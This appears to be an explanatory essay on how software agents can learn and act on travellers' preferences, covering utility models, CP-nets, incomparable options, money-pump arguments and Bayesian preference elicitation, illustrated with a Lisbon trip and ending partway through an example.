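# Software agents that decide for people: choices without one correct answer and preferences that change

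## What makes these decisions hard to program in advance

A software agent is a program that acts on a person's behalf with some freedom in how it does so. In the early 1990s, researchers were building agents that sort mail and arrange meetings for their users. Current agents, which run on language models, also book travel and pay for goods. *Delegation* means giving an agent authority to decide or act for a person within stated limits. Norvig and Cohn write in *Adaptive Software* that users want the agent to do the right thing, meaning whatever the user considers right at that point. This is hard to program because someone has to write the agent before then.

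Some decisions are easy to program in advance, such as a standing order to pay the rent on the first of the month, which can run for years. Booking a trip is harder to program because several considerations affect the choice at once, many outcomes would be acceptable, and the traveller may still be working out what she wants.

### A flight and a hotel

Suppose a user in Boston has a three-day meeting in Lisbon that starts at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. She tells her agent to book a flight and a hotel. The agent can read her calendar and past bookings, search fares and rooms, and pay with her card.

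Every flight and every room has *attributes*, the features that matter to the choice, such as price, arrival time, number of stops, distance from the meeting and noise. A *preference* is a traveler's ranking of one outcome above another. It may be partial (she ranks some pairs of hotels and has no view on others), conditional (she wants an aisle seat, but only on long flights) or temporary. A programmer in a hurry might not model these preferences and instead give the agent three rules: take the cheapest fare, fly nonstop if a nonstop flight exists, and book the same hotel as last time.

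An agent follows a rule to book the cheapest fare, which is $410. A checked bag costs another $70. The flight lands at 11:50 p.m. on Monday, after the trains have stopped, so the traveler also pays $40 for a taxi, which brings the total to $520. Another fare costs $480, includes the bag and lands on Monday afternoon, when the train into town costs $2, for a total of $482. Following the rule saves $70 on the ticket but makes the whole journey $38 more expensive.

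After missing a connection one winter, a traveler made a rule to fly only nonstop so that she wouldn't arrive late. This week the only nonstop with seats left lands on Tuesday at 11:20, more than an hour after her meeting starts. Following the rule makes her late, although a flight with a comfortable layover would have gotten her there the day before.

She last stayed at the hotel two years ago, for a meeting next door. The new meeting is forty minutes away across the city, and this time her ten-year-old son is coming along. She also did not much like the hotel, and took it because it was what was left. A past booking shows only that she accepted a room given what was available that day. *MAESTRO* (2026), a design for a conversational booking agent, instructs the language model that keeps the user's preference list to store wishes the user states freely, but to store nothing when the user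 merely picks one of a few offered items in order to move on, or when in doubt.

None of these rules is stupid. Each would do well on most trips, which is why people write them.

### Four reasons for failure

An agent can fix some of a user's omissions by asking a question, but many are harder to fix. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test for shopping and travel agents, opens with a person who wants a flight to New York but forgets to give the dates. The person will bend on layovers but not on price, and no available flight fits their budget. They also do not realise that checked luggage matters to them until the agent shows a fare that includes it. The agent can get the dates by asking, but asking about luggage at the outset might not have revealed that preference.

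Real travellers have the same difficulty. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. One traveller knew roughly what kind of hotel she wanted but could not turn it into keywords or filters, so she preferred to browse until she recognised it. The professionals sent out intake forms, which clients often left incomplete or ignored. Conversation worked better. One travel agent asked new clients for a memorable experience from an earlier trip, heard about a dinner in Paris, and concluded that food would matter on the next one. Another, told that a client liked hiking, asked whether that meant paved paths or dirt tracks through the mountains. Finding out preferences by asking questions or showing options, as these travel agents do, is called *elicitation*. Seventeen interviews with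 a convenience sample cannot show how common the difficulty is, but they give reason to doubt that a longer intake form would solve it.

An agent can look up some of what a user leaves out of a request, without having to ask. In *Last to board*, a reporter for The Business Times asked an Indian booking site's assistant for a trip to the first two days of a financial technology festival in Mumbai, with a hotel near the venue and a total budget of 50,000 rupees. The assistant offered flights a week too early. The company's co-founder conceded that the assistant should have looked up the festival's dates, and explained that the company had restricted it to certain sources to keep it from doing things it was not meant to do. A gap in a request may be a fact the agent can look up, a wish the user has not stated, or a wish the user has not yet formed. A preference that a person forms while choosing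 is called a *constructed preference*, and because it forms during the choice, the way the question is asked affects it.

Rules also fail because the factors interact. How much a late arrival matters depends on when the meeting starts, whether the trains are running and whether the traveller has a child along. Sun and colleagues noticed that a booked flight or hotel fixes times and places, which narrows every later choice. The items in a plan also affect each other's value. One of their travellers, who tried an AI planning tool in 2024, had expressed a general interest in museums and objected when his itinerary included four museum visits in three days. Each museum suited his stated interest, but the value of a fourth visit depended on the other three.

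Current agents still get this wrong. *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved a user to a different train but kept a 14:00 reservation the user could no longer reach. The times still did not fit after three more corrections from the user. The case was chosen to highlight the paper's own method, so it illustrates the failure but is little evidence of how often it happens. The Mumbai assistant made a related mistake when it showed hotels only after the reporter had booked the flight, although both had to come out of the same budget.

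Nobody can write enough rules to cover the interactions, because there are too many combinations. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose a trip has ten attributes, each with three possible values, such as a low, middling or high price. If the attributes do not interact, the programmer needs thirty scores, three for each attribute, and the agent adds up the ten that apply. This is called an additive utility. If any attribute may change the importance of any other, the programmer needs a separate number for each of the 3^10, or 59,049, possible trips. Real preferences require somewhere between thirty and 59,049 numbers. But a programmer who adds exceptions to the cheapest-fare rule, such as "unless it lands after ten at night" and then "unless the hotel is at the airport", is starting to list the combinations one by one.

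Even a complete list would not always identify a single best option, because several outcomes may be equally defensible. In *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, a reporter for Afar had Meta's Muse agent look for flights from Washington to Cancún. It found one option that saved money but had a tight layover, and another that gave more time on the beach. A sensible person could choose either. Sometimes two options are equally good, and sometimes neither is better but they are not exactly equal either, which philosophers call incomparability. In both cases, a fixed rule still picks one, using whatever tie-break the programmer wrote. This may not harm the trip, but the user never learns that there was a choice.

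The programmer also can't settle such cases by finding out what most people like. Two of the travellers whom Sun and colleagues interviewed were planning a return to a city they knew. One wanted to see the old places again and reminisce, while the other wanted to avoid every area she had already explored. A rule that recommends what the user enjoyed last time would suit the first traveller but send the second to the places she wants to avoid, and a program could not distinguish between them using their bookings.

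Finally, people's wishes change after someone has written the rule. Our traveller missed her winter connection some time ago and may no longer mind a layover. But a different choice may not mean that her preferences have changed. If she books a more expensive, quieter room because her son is with her, her situation is new, but her ranking of hotels for family trips may be the same as before. If she used to care more about price than sleep and now pays for a quieter room when she travels alone, what she wants has changed, which is called *preference change*. If she clicked on the wrong room, the booking is noise. The booking record looks the same in all three cases, but the agent should respond differently to each.

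Preferences can also become more specific during a single search. A mother in the interviews began by filtering for child-friendly restaurants, then ruled out one of the results after reading a review that called it the noisiest restaurant the reviewer had ever been in. She had no rule about noise before she read the review, so she could not have given one to an agent in advance.

These reasons overlap in practice, but they call for different fixes. The same-hotel rule went wrong in Lisbon both because she hadn't mentioned her son and because how well the hotel suited her depended on where the meeting was. A question can fill a gap that the user knows about. When factors interact, the agent needs a richer *user model*, which is whatever it stores or believes about this user's preferences, circumstances and limits. When several choices are defensible, the agent has reason to show the user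 more than one. When the user's wishes shift, some of what the agent has stored is out of date. An agent that responds to all four problems by asking more questions will annoy its user and still make bad choices.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some booking decisions have a right answer that a program can check, while others depend on the traveler's preferences. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, from Engadget (2026), relays a case from a law firm in which an AI concierge booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for someone flying to Naples, Italy. A program could catch that mistake by comparing the ticket with the hotel confirmation. But only the traveler can decide whether a quiet room in the Italian Naples is worth a longer walk to the station.

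The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* makes a similar distinction in its section *Preference*. A goal is a statement that is true or false of the final state, such as "Sam has coffee." Preferences in the strict sense involve trade-offs. They are ordinal if only the order matters, as when Sam ranks cappuccino above black coffee and black coffee above tea. They are cardinal if the size of the difference also matters, as in how much mess in the kitchen Sam will tolerate for an exceptionally good cup. "She is in Lisbon by ten on Tuesday with a room booked" is a goal, but it leaves out most of what makes the trip good or bad.

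A choice with no single right answer can still have many wrong ones. A flight that costs more, lands later and stops more often than another available flight is a mistake for nearly everyone, and an agent can rule it out without knowing anything about its user. Afar's reporter described a similar case. Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 nonstop flight to Cancún, while Google's ordinary conversational search, given the same requirements, found a flight for $138 less in under ten seconds. The agent's choice was an error rather than a matter of taste, unless the more expensive flight had some advantage that the reporter did not mention.

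People who build tests want every task to be checkable, and they can design tasks that way. In *AcCoRD*'s travel tasks, each pool of flights or hotels contains exactly one option that satisfies all the user's preferences, and the agent has to find it. This makes scoring possible, but it excludes cases where two flights are both defensible choices. It also differs from real booking sites, where a traveller has no assurance that any option will satisfy every preference.

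### From written rules to agents that learn

The idea of an agent that learns about its user instead of following her instructions took shape in the early 1990s as a response to two older methods. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes the problems with both. In the first, users wrote the rules themselves. They had to notice that an agent could help, create it, spell out its instructions in an abstract language, and update them as their habits changed. *Intelligent Software* (Maes) gives the example of an executive whose rule forwards every message containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. Such a rule would also forward a note about meeting a doctor. In the second method, engineers gave the agent extensive knowledge about the task and the user. This took an enormous amount of work for each application, and the knowledge could not adapt to an individual user's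 changing habits.

Maes and Kozierok proposed that the agent watch what the user does, remember it, and suggest the same action when a similar situation comes up. For this to work, they said, using the application must involve a lot of repetitive behaviour, and that behaviour must differ from user to user. Mail and calendars meet both conditions. Travel differs from user to user but involves very little repetition, since someone who answers forty messages a day may book four trips a year, no two of them alike. Middleton's review, *Interface agents*, lists one system from the period, Sardine, that negotiated with travel agents to buy an airline ticket, but it worked from preferences that the user had specified.

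Language models loosen the first condition. A user can tell such an agent what she wants in ordinary words, and the model already contains general knowledge about trips, so the agent doesn't need forty examples first. It can also make the booking. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a payment feature that lets its personal agents, called Dots, buy things for users. According to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), the user has to approve each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* that OpenAI also plans to let users set spending limits and conditions in advance, so that the agent can complete purchases with less supervision. A spending limit brings back the old problem because it is a fixed rule, and both the $410 fare and the hotel across the city would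 fall within it.

Several kinds of research bear on how an agent should handle such a trip, and they can settle different questions. Formal theory can show which preferences are coherent and what a program must store to represent them, even if nobody has such preferences. Laboratory experiments show how people choose when a researcher varies one thing and holds the rest constant. Only field trials can show what survives daily use. Middleton calls a user trial the best test of whether an agent helps, but adds that the published ones follow no consistent method. Simulated users, which are programs (usually language models) that play the person, make it easy to measure hundreds of cases, but the agent is then serving another program rather than a person.

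## Theory: several interacting factors and options that cannot be ranked

An agent that books the Lisbon trip has to store the traveller's preferences in some form, and that form limits which preferences it can act on. Decision analysts studied this problem for human decision-makers before programmers studied it for agents. Their standard reference is a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa on *multi-attribute utility theory*, which assigns a single number to an option that is good in some respects and bad in others.

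### Adding up separate scores

The simplest form is the additive utility, which Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, write as

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

where x is a trip and x₁ to xₙ are the values of its n attributes. Each v runs from 0, for the worst value of that attribute, to 1, for the best. Each λ is a weight: the amount by which the total rises when that attribute goes from worst to best and nothing else changes. If price has a weight of 60 and arrival time a weight of 40, a trip with the best price and a middling arrival time (v = 0.5) scores 60 + 20 = 80.

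Additive models are the most widely used in practice, according to Braziunas and Boutilier, partly because an agent can ask about one attribute at a time. People have trouble weighing more than five or six attributes at once. The models also need little storage. Ten yes-or-no attributes (nonstop or not, breakfast or not) require ten weights, while listing a value for every possible trip would require 2^10, or 1,024, numbers.

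The saving depends on a condition called additive independence. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) defines it as indifference between any two gambles that offer the same chance of each value of each attribute, considered singly, regardless of which values occur together. In the paper's example, a person scores being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy and poor at 2, ill and wealthy at 1, and ill and poor at 0. One gamble gives her each of the four outcomes with probability 1/4. Another gives her an even chance of having both health and wealth or neither. Both gambles give her a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, but the first is worth 2 to her and the second 2.5, a difference that no sum of separate scores for health and wealth can produce.

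This failure is fairly mild, because the person prefers health to illness whether she is rich or poor. Adding two points for health and one for wealth would rank her four outcomes correctly and be wrong only about gambles. Multiplying a health score (3 for health, 1 for illness) by a wealth score (2 for wealth, 1 for poverty) and subtracting 1 would get the gambles right too. But multiplying positive scores can only make one attribute amplify the effect of another. It can't reverse which value of an attribute she prefers, as happens with travel preferences.

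### When the better hotel depends on the flight

Suppose our traveller can land on Monday afternoon or just before midnight, and can stay in the centre of Lisbon or beside the airport. She scores the four combinations like this:

| | Central hotel | Airport hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | 10 | 6 |
| Late arrival | 1 | 5 |

A traveller who lands in the afternoon wants to stay in the city centre so she can spend the evening there. But if she lands near midnight, after the trains have stopped, she would rather stay within walking distance of the airport than cross the city.

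No additive utility can reproduce these scores, or even their order. An additive utility adds the same amount for a given hotel on both flights, so it cannot rank the central hotel above the airport hotel after an early arrival and below it after a late one. Adjusting the weights or collecting more data won't help. The additive utility closest to the table (by least squares) gives 8 to an early arrival and 3 to a late one, with either hotel. An agent using it would treat her as indifferent between the hotels and presumably book the cheaper one, although she has a strong preference on each flight. The two preferences are opposite, so they cancel out in the average.

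The table violates preferential independence, a weaker condition than additive independence. Under this condition, a person's ranking of the values of one attribute stays the same whatever the values of the others. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) gives the choice of wine and a main course as a familiar violation, but assumes that the condition holds, on the grounds that it does in most decision problems. This assumption may be true of comparing laptops but is less plausible for planning a trip, where each booking fixes times and places for the next one, as Sun and colleagues' travellers found.

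### Conditions instead of numbers

People often state such preferences as conditions: "if I get in late, put me near the airport." Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, turned statements of this kind into a representation that a program can reason with. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, has a node for each attribute, and an arrow runs from one attribute to another if the first affects what the person wants from the second. Each node has a table of preferences for every combination of values of the attributes that point to it. For our traveller, an arrow runs from arrival to hotel, and the tables contain three statements:

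- She prefers an early arrival to a late one.
- Given an early arrival, she prefers the central hotel.
- Given a late arrival, she prefers the airport hotel.

Each statement applies with everything else held equal. The second statement puts early-central above early-airport. The first puts early-airport above late-airport, since the hotel is the same in both. The third puts late-airport above late-central. Together, these comparisons give the full order of the table, 10, 6, 5, 1, although she has supplied no numbers. Boutilier and colleagues describe a dinner with the same structure, where the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with the fish and red with the vegetables. They found it somewhat surprising that so little information ranks every outcome. The structure also gives the attribute at the start of an arrow priority over the one at its end, so a late arrival with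 the preferred hotel for that time ranks below an early arrival with the less preferred one.

That priority comes from the first statement, and a traveller might not intend it. If she would rather arrive late than be stuck at the airport hotel all evening, her preference about arrival also depends on the hotel, and the network needs arrows in both directions, which form a loop. Boutilier and colleagues show that a network without loops always has at least one consistent ranking, but a network with a loop may have none.

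CP-nets are compact when few attributes affect each other. If each of ten yes-or-no attributes depends on at most two others, the user supplies at most forty statements. The agent can also find the best trip quickly by following the network's arrows and giving each attribute its preferred value, given the choices already made. If only late flights have seats, it sets arrival to "late" and therefore chooses the airport hotel.

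Comparing two particular trips can be much harder. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) cites a proof that deciding whether a CP-net implies that one outcome is better than another is NP-hard, even when the network has no loops. This means that no known method stays fast on every case as the number of attributes grows. A computer can easily handle ten attributes, so the more serious limitation for a booking agent is that the network often does not rank the two trips at all. Suppose the example also includes price, with cheaper preferred to dearer. The network then cannot rank an expensive early flight against a cheap late one, which is the comparison travellers most often want help with, because the user has never stated how much an early arrival is worth.

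*Generalised additive utility* (GAI) puts the numbers back and still allows interactions. The utility is again a sum, but each term may cover a small group of attributes, and the groups may overlap. For the trip it could be

u = f(arrival, hotel) + g(hotel, breakfast) + h(price)

where f is the table of four scores above, and g allows breakfast to matter more at the airport, where little else is open. If a point is worth $20 to the traveller, the agent can work out that an early arrival with a central hotel is worth up to $100 more than a late one with an airport hotel, other things equal. Ten yes-or-no attributes, linked in a chain of nine overlapping pairs, take 36 numbers. At one extreme GAI reduces to the plain additive formula, and at the other to a single table of all 1,024 outcomes. Most realistic problems arguably lie somewhere between, in Braziunas and Boutilier's view.

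The numbers in a GAI model are harder to interpret than additive weights. If we add 5 to both of the central hotel's entries in f and subtract 5 from both of its entries in g, the total for every trip stays the same. But f now gives 6 to a late arrival with a central hotel and 5 to a late arrival with an airport hotel, which looks like the opposite of what the traveller wants. An agent therefore can't fill in one table by asking about that table alone. Braziunas and Boutilier have the agent fix the neighbouring attributes at agreed values whenever it asks about a group ("assume that breakfast is included"), which gives each number a definite meaning. The designer also has to decide which attributes belong together, because a model that puts arrival and hotel in separate groups has the same failure as the additive model.

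### Unknown weights, ties and gaps

All of these methods can leave the agent with several trips it cannot rank. Sometimes the traveller has a ranking and the agent doesn't know it. Suppose four flights differ only in total cost and in when they land on Monday: $560 at noon, $482 at 3 p.m., $430 at 9 p.m., and $520 at 11:50 p.m. The last costs more and lands later than the 9 p.m. flight, so the agent can discard it however the traveller weighs cost against arrival time. Among the other three, each earlier flight costs more. The best one depends on how much she would pay to land an hour earlier: the 9 p.m. flight if less than about $8.67, the 3 p.m. flight if between that and $26, and the noon flight if more than $26. So there is a correct answer, and the agent might find it by asking her a single question.

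An agent that can't ask the user what she prefers can still limit how much she could lose. Braziunas and Boutilier use a rule called minimax regret. For each option, the agent works out the most the user could lose by getting it instead of her true favourite, then chooses the option for which that loss is smallest. If an hour is worth between nothing and $30 to this traveller, the most she could lose is $130 with the noon flight, $140 with the 9 p.m. flight and $52 with the 3 p.m. flight. The agent therefore books the 3 p.m. flight, without knowing exactly how much an hour is worth to her.

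In other cases the traveller has no favourite. Two identical rooms on the same corridor are equally good, so asking her to choose between them wastes her time.

Now she has to choose between two hotels in central Lisbon. One is an old guesthouse with a garden, half an hour's walk from the meeting, at $150 a night. The other is a modern place across the road from the meeting, with a pool for her son, at $170. She has looked at both and prefers neither. One way to check whether they are tied is to lower the price of the guesthouse to $145. She prefers the guesthouse at $145 to the same guesthouse at $150, so if the two hotels had been exactly equal, the discount would make the guesthouse the better choice. If she still has no preference, they weren't equal.

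The small-improvement argument concludes that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the argument's history. R. Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later wrote the standard book on multi-attribute utility with Keeney. The best-known example, from Joseph Raz in 1986, is a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

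### What lies behind the gap

Raz thought that the options in such cases cannot be compared. On his view, neither is better, they are not equal, and there is nothing further to find out about how they compare. Reason supports each career, and a person may choose either. Ruth Chang agrees that none of the three usual relations holds, but she argues in *The possibility of parity* (2002) that the options can still be comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par".

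Chang's argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is better than that last sculptor, so the two are comparable. She holds that a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If we apply this to each sculptor in turn, back up the series, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. The same argument applies to the guesthouse if we add street noise a little at a time until the modern hotel is clearly better. A sceptic can object that small steps that each look harmless can add up to a false conclusion, as in the old puzzle where losing one hair never makes a man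 bald, and so nobody is ever bald.

Others deny that there is a gap. On one view, one hotel is better for the traveller, but she can't tell which. John Broome has defended another view, that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and the two hotels are a borderline case. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness, because a small discount would not settle a borderline case either. Chang replies that her hard cases are not borderline applications of a vague word. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and the traveller's behaviour alone is unlikely to settle it, because on all of these accounts she would hesitate and the $5 would not decide her choice.

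Explanations of why a person cannot rank two options differ in whether an agent should expect more information to help. If one hotel is better and a traveller does not know which, clearer photographs or another evening to think might help her. If the hotels are on a par or incomparable, she could know everything about both and still have no ranking. If "better" is vague, she would have to decide how to apply the word when pressed for an answer, and might decide differently each time.

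The agent also needs a way to store a gap in its ranking. It can keep a set of utility functions and count one option as better only when every function scores it higher. Every function scores the guesthouse higher at $145 than at $150, but only some score it above the modern hotel. This works better than giving each hotel a range of scores and counting one as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed such a rule, and Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, rejects his model for breaking basic axioms of comparison. For example, if the guesthouse's range is 60 to 80 at $150 and 61 to 81 at $145, the ranges overlap, so the agent would not recognise that the same room is better when it costs less.

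An agent would use the same structure, a set of functions, for a traveller whose weights it hasn't yet learned. If she has a ranking to report, her answers to the agent's questions remove functions from the set, but if she has none, functions that rank the options differently will remain however many questions she answers.

### The money pump

Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends completeness as a requirement of rationality. On his account, a person can meet it without having compared the options already, as long as she would prefer one or be indifferent if she did compare them. The traveller with the two hotels fails even this test, because she has compared the hotels and still neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

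Critics object that such gaps let an agent make a series of permissible choices that leaves it worse off. In the traveller's case, A is the guesthouse at $150, A− is the same guesthouse at $155, and B is the modern hotel. The traveller prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and the guesthouse at either price.

1. The agent holds a reservation for A. Someone offers to swap it for B. B is no worse than A, so the agent may accept.
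2. Now it holds B, and someone offers A−. A− is no worse than B, so the agent may accept again.
3. It has ended up with the room it started with and pays $5 a night more for it.

This could not have happened if A and B were exactly equally good. B would then be better than A−, as A is, and the agent would refuse the second swap.

Even without a swindler, an agent that checks prices every night and rebooks whenever something "no worse" appears could make the same swaps. The agent was only permitted to make them, though, so one could say that a sensible agent would decline the first. Gustafsson agrees that accepting it is the mistake, since the swap can't lead to anything better than A and might lead to A−. But he shows that in a different case, the same caution requires the agent to lose money. Suppose it holds A and knows that it will get up to four offers, which end as soon as it accepts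 one: the guesthouse at $155, then the guesthouse at $160, then the modern hotel at $170, then the modern hotel at $175. If it declines all four, it keeps A.

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer, where it might take the modern hotel at $175, since that is no worse than A. Declining the third offer therefore risks paying $175 for a hotel available at $170, with no chance of getting anything it prefers, so it would accept the third. At the second offer, it is then choosing between the guesthouse at $160 and the modern hotel at $170, and it might take either. Declining the first offer therefore risks paying $160 for the guesthouse instead of $155, again with no chance of getting anything it prefers. So it accepts the first offer and pays $5 more for a room it could have kept at the original price by declining all four offers.

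An agent can avoid both traps simply by remembering what it has passed up and refusing anything worse. After swapping A for B, it turns down A− because A− is worse than A. In the longer trap, it would refuse the modern hotel at $175 once it had declined the same hotel at $170, so the agent no longer has to guard against that fourth offer in its earlier choices. It ends with the guesthouse at $150 or the modern hotel at $170, neither of which is worse than anything it could have had.

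Gustafsson objects that the memory rule makes a choice depend on options that are no longer available. Once the agent has given up A, he argues, only the remaining options should guide it. He calls this principle decision-tree separability, and the argument for completeness relies on it. Under the memory rule, two agents with the same user and the same two hotels to choose from may act differently because one of them used to hold A. The central disagreement is over whether that is irrational or merely consistent. For a booking agent it seems a minor drawback, since the agent can easily keep a record of its own bookings and would otherwise have to invent a ranking that the traveller doesn't have.

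The rule has drawbacks, though. By refusing A− after taking B, the agent behaves as if the traveller preferred B to A−, which she has never said. Each choice among unranked options can rule out others later, so an arbitrary early pick affects the rest of the trip. The rule can also block a real change of mind. If her son decides not to come, the pool stops mattering, and the guesthouse at $155 may be exactly what she now wants. Broome's answer to repeated switching allows this, because he sees nothing irrational in going back to a rejected option, even a slightly worse one, provided the person disowns the earlier choice and does not endorse both at once. An agent would need to drop the remembered option when its user disowns the choice, which requires it to notice that her preferences or circumstances have changed.

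### Choosing among unranked options

Whether an agent may book anything in these cases depends on what justifies a choice. If a choice must be at least as good as every alternative, the agent cannot justify booking either hotel. Amartya Sen called this standard optimization and distinguished it from maximization, which requires only that no available option be better. Under maximization, the agent may book either hotel. Chang thinks it is roughly right that a person may choose either of two options that are on a par, but she holds that a choice between truly incomparable options cannot be justified. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that small-improvement arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice. If a traveller needs a bed on Monday night, the agent has a practical reason to use maximization, because booking neither hotel is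 worse than booking either.

Picking one is reasonable when the options are tied, or when they are unranked and the booking is easy to reverse. Even when options are unranked, the agent should discard any option that is clearly worse than another and accept a free improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle from Caspar Hare about such improvements. In a version adapted to the trip, two booking sites use the same coin toss to assign the traveller one of the two hotels, but they always assign different hotels. One site adds a $5 voucher. However the coin lands, the hotel with the voucher is not better for her than the other hotel without it. Hare advises taking the voucher anyway, since it gives her the same chances of the same two hotels plus $5.

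A short list makes more sense when the choice will shape the trip and the traveller may care about making it herself. Chang thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one option, and the commitment gives her a new reason to stick with it. If that is right, the agent's coin toss is a poor substitute, because it doesn't commit the traveller to anything. The list should offer options that differ, such as the guesthouse and the modern hotel, instead of five versions of the guesthouse. Boutilier and colleagues prove that an agent can always quickly sort options in an order that never contradicts a loop-free CP-net. But when the CP-net doesn't rank two options against each other, the agent has to make up their order on the screen, and a user may mistake the top item for a recommendation.

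Asking is most useful when the agent is missing a fact or a weight. If she can say how much she would pay to land an hour earlier, the agent can choose among the three flights. Asking which hotel she prefers may not get a useful answer if she has no preference between them. The agent could then mention a small discount on one. If the discount decides the matter, the hotels were tied or nearly so. If it doesn't, more questions of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the agent can book one hotel and tell her about the other while she can still switch.

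## Methods for learning what a user wants

An agent choosing among the three Monday flights to Lisbon still needs to know how much an earlier arrival is worth to the traveller. It can ask her or estimate this from flights she has chosen before. The methods below make the simplifying assumption that her preferences are fixed but unknown to the agent. The methods for keeping a user model up to date have to relax that assumption.

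### Updating a guess after one choice

Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses about the traveller: she cares mainly about time, or she cares mainly about price. It has no reason to favour either, so it gives each a probability of one half. It then finds that she chose a nonstop flight over a cheaper one with a stop on an earlier trip. Assume that a traveller who cares mainly about time would make that choice in 80 percent of cases, and one who cares mainly about price would make it in 30 percent, perhaps because the cheaper flight sometimes leaves at five in the morning.

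Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed choice and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(time | nonstop) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 8/11

The probability that she is time-minded rises from 50 to about 73 percent, which leaves 3/11 for price. The agent now has to book one of two flights for the new trip, and their value depends on which kind of traveller she is:

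| | Time-minded | Price-minded |
|---|---|---|
| Nonstop flight | 10 | 2 |
| Cheap flight | 4 | 9 |

The nonstop has an expected utility of 8/11 × 10 + 3/11 × 2, or about 7.8. The cheap flight has 8/11 × 4 + 3/11 × 9, or about 5.4, so the agent should book the nonstop. Without the record of one earlier trip, it would have booked the cheap flight, which then had an expected utility of 6.5 compared with 6 for the nonstop. There is still a 3 in 11 chance that the agent is wrong about her.

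### What an answer is worth

The agent could ask her before booking. If her answer were certain to be right, the agent would book the nonstop for a time-minded traveller and the cheap flight for a price-minded one, with an expected utility of 8/11 × 10 + 3/11 × 9, or about 9.7. That is about 1.9 more than booking at once. This difference is the *value of information*, the amount by which the agent can expect to improve its decision by getting an answer first. It equals the 3/11 chance that the nonstop is the wrong flight multiplied by the 7 points she would then lose.

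Real answers are less reliable. If she describes herself wrongly one time in five, the question is worth only about 0.65. And if she had chosen the nonstop on two earlier trips instead of one, the same question would be worth nothing. Treating the two choices as independent evidence, the agent would put the probability of "time-minded" at 88 percent. If she then said that she cared about price, it would fall to 64 percent, but the nonstop is the better booking whenever that probability is above 54 percent. Whatever she said, the agent would book the same flight. (Whether a question worth 1.9 points justifies an interruption is a matter for the design analysis.)

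Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built an interviewing method on this measure. Instead of two hypotheses, their program starts with a probability distribution over whole utility functions, estimated from other people who faced the same decision. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the best decision given the current probabilities.
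2. Estimate how much the user would lose, on average, if the program stopped and recommended that decision.
3. If the expected loss is below a set limit, stop. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the probabilities with the answer.

The questions are *standard gambles*. The program asks the user to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1, her utility for the guaranteed outcome is the value of p at which she has no preference between the two options. In a conventional interview, the interviewer raises or lowers p until they find that value, then starts again on the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues' program moves between outcomes and asks only questions whose answers might change the decision.

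Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on prenatal diagnosis, where a woman weighs the information from a test against the risk that the test causes a miscarriage. The model had 108 outcomes. An earlier study had recorded the utility functions of 51 pregnant women, and they used four-fifths of these to estimate the starting probabilities and the rest as test cases. Depending on the mother's age, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions under a looser limit on expected loss and 5.9 to 9.0 under a stricter one. Under the looser limit, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst loss was 0.28, compared with 0.087 under the stricter limit. A very short interview can therefore work well on average and still serve one person badly.

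The answers in this test came from the stored utility functions, so they were always consistent. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that people find standard gambles difficult and that many answer inconsistently even after training. Their program reduces the problem somewhat, because its questions are usually far from the point of indifference, where people are most likely to make errors.

### Questions that pay off only together

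Chajewska and colleagues' program values each question as if it were the last it will ask. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example in which this goes wrong. The example can be recast as a trip to a city surrounded by a ring of six districts. The traveller loves two neighbouring districts, each worth about 0.95 to her, and dislikes the other four, each worth about 0.05, but the agent doesn't know which two she loves. It can book one of six packages, each of which gives her an equal chance of staying in either of two neighbouring districts, or a hotel elsewhere that is certain to be worth about 0.75.

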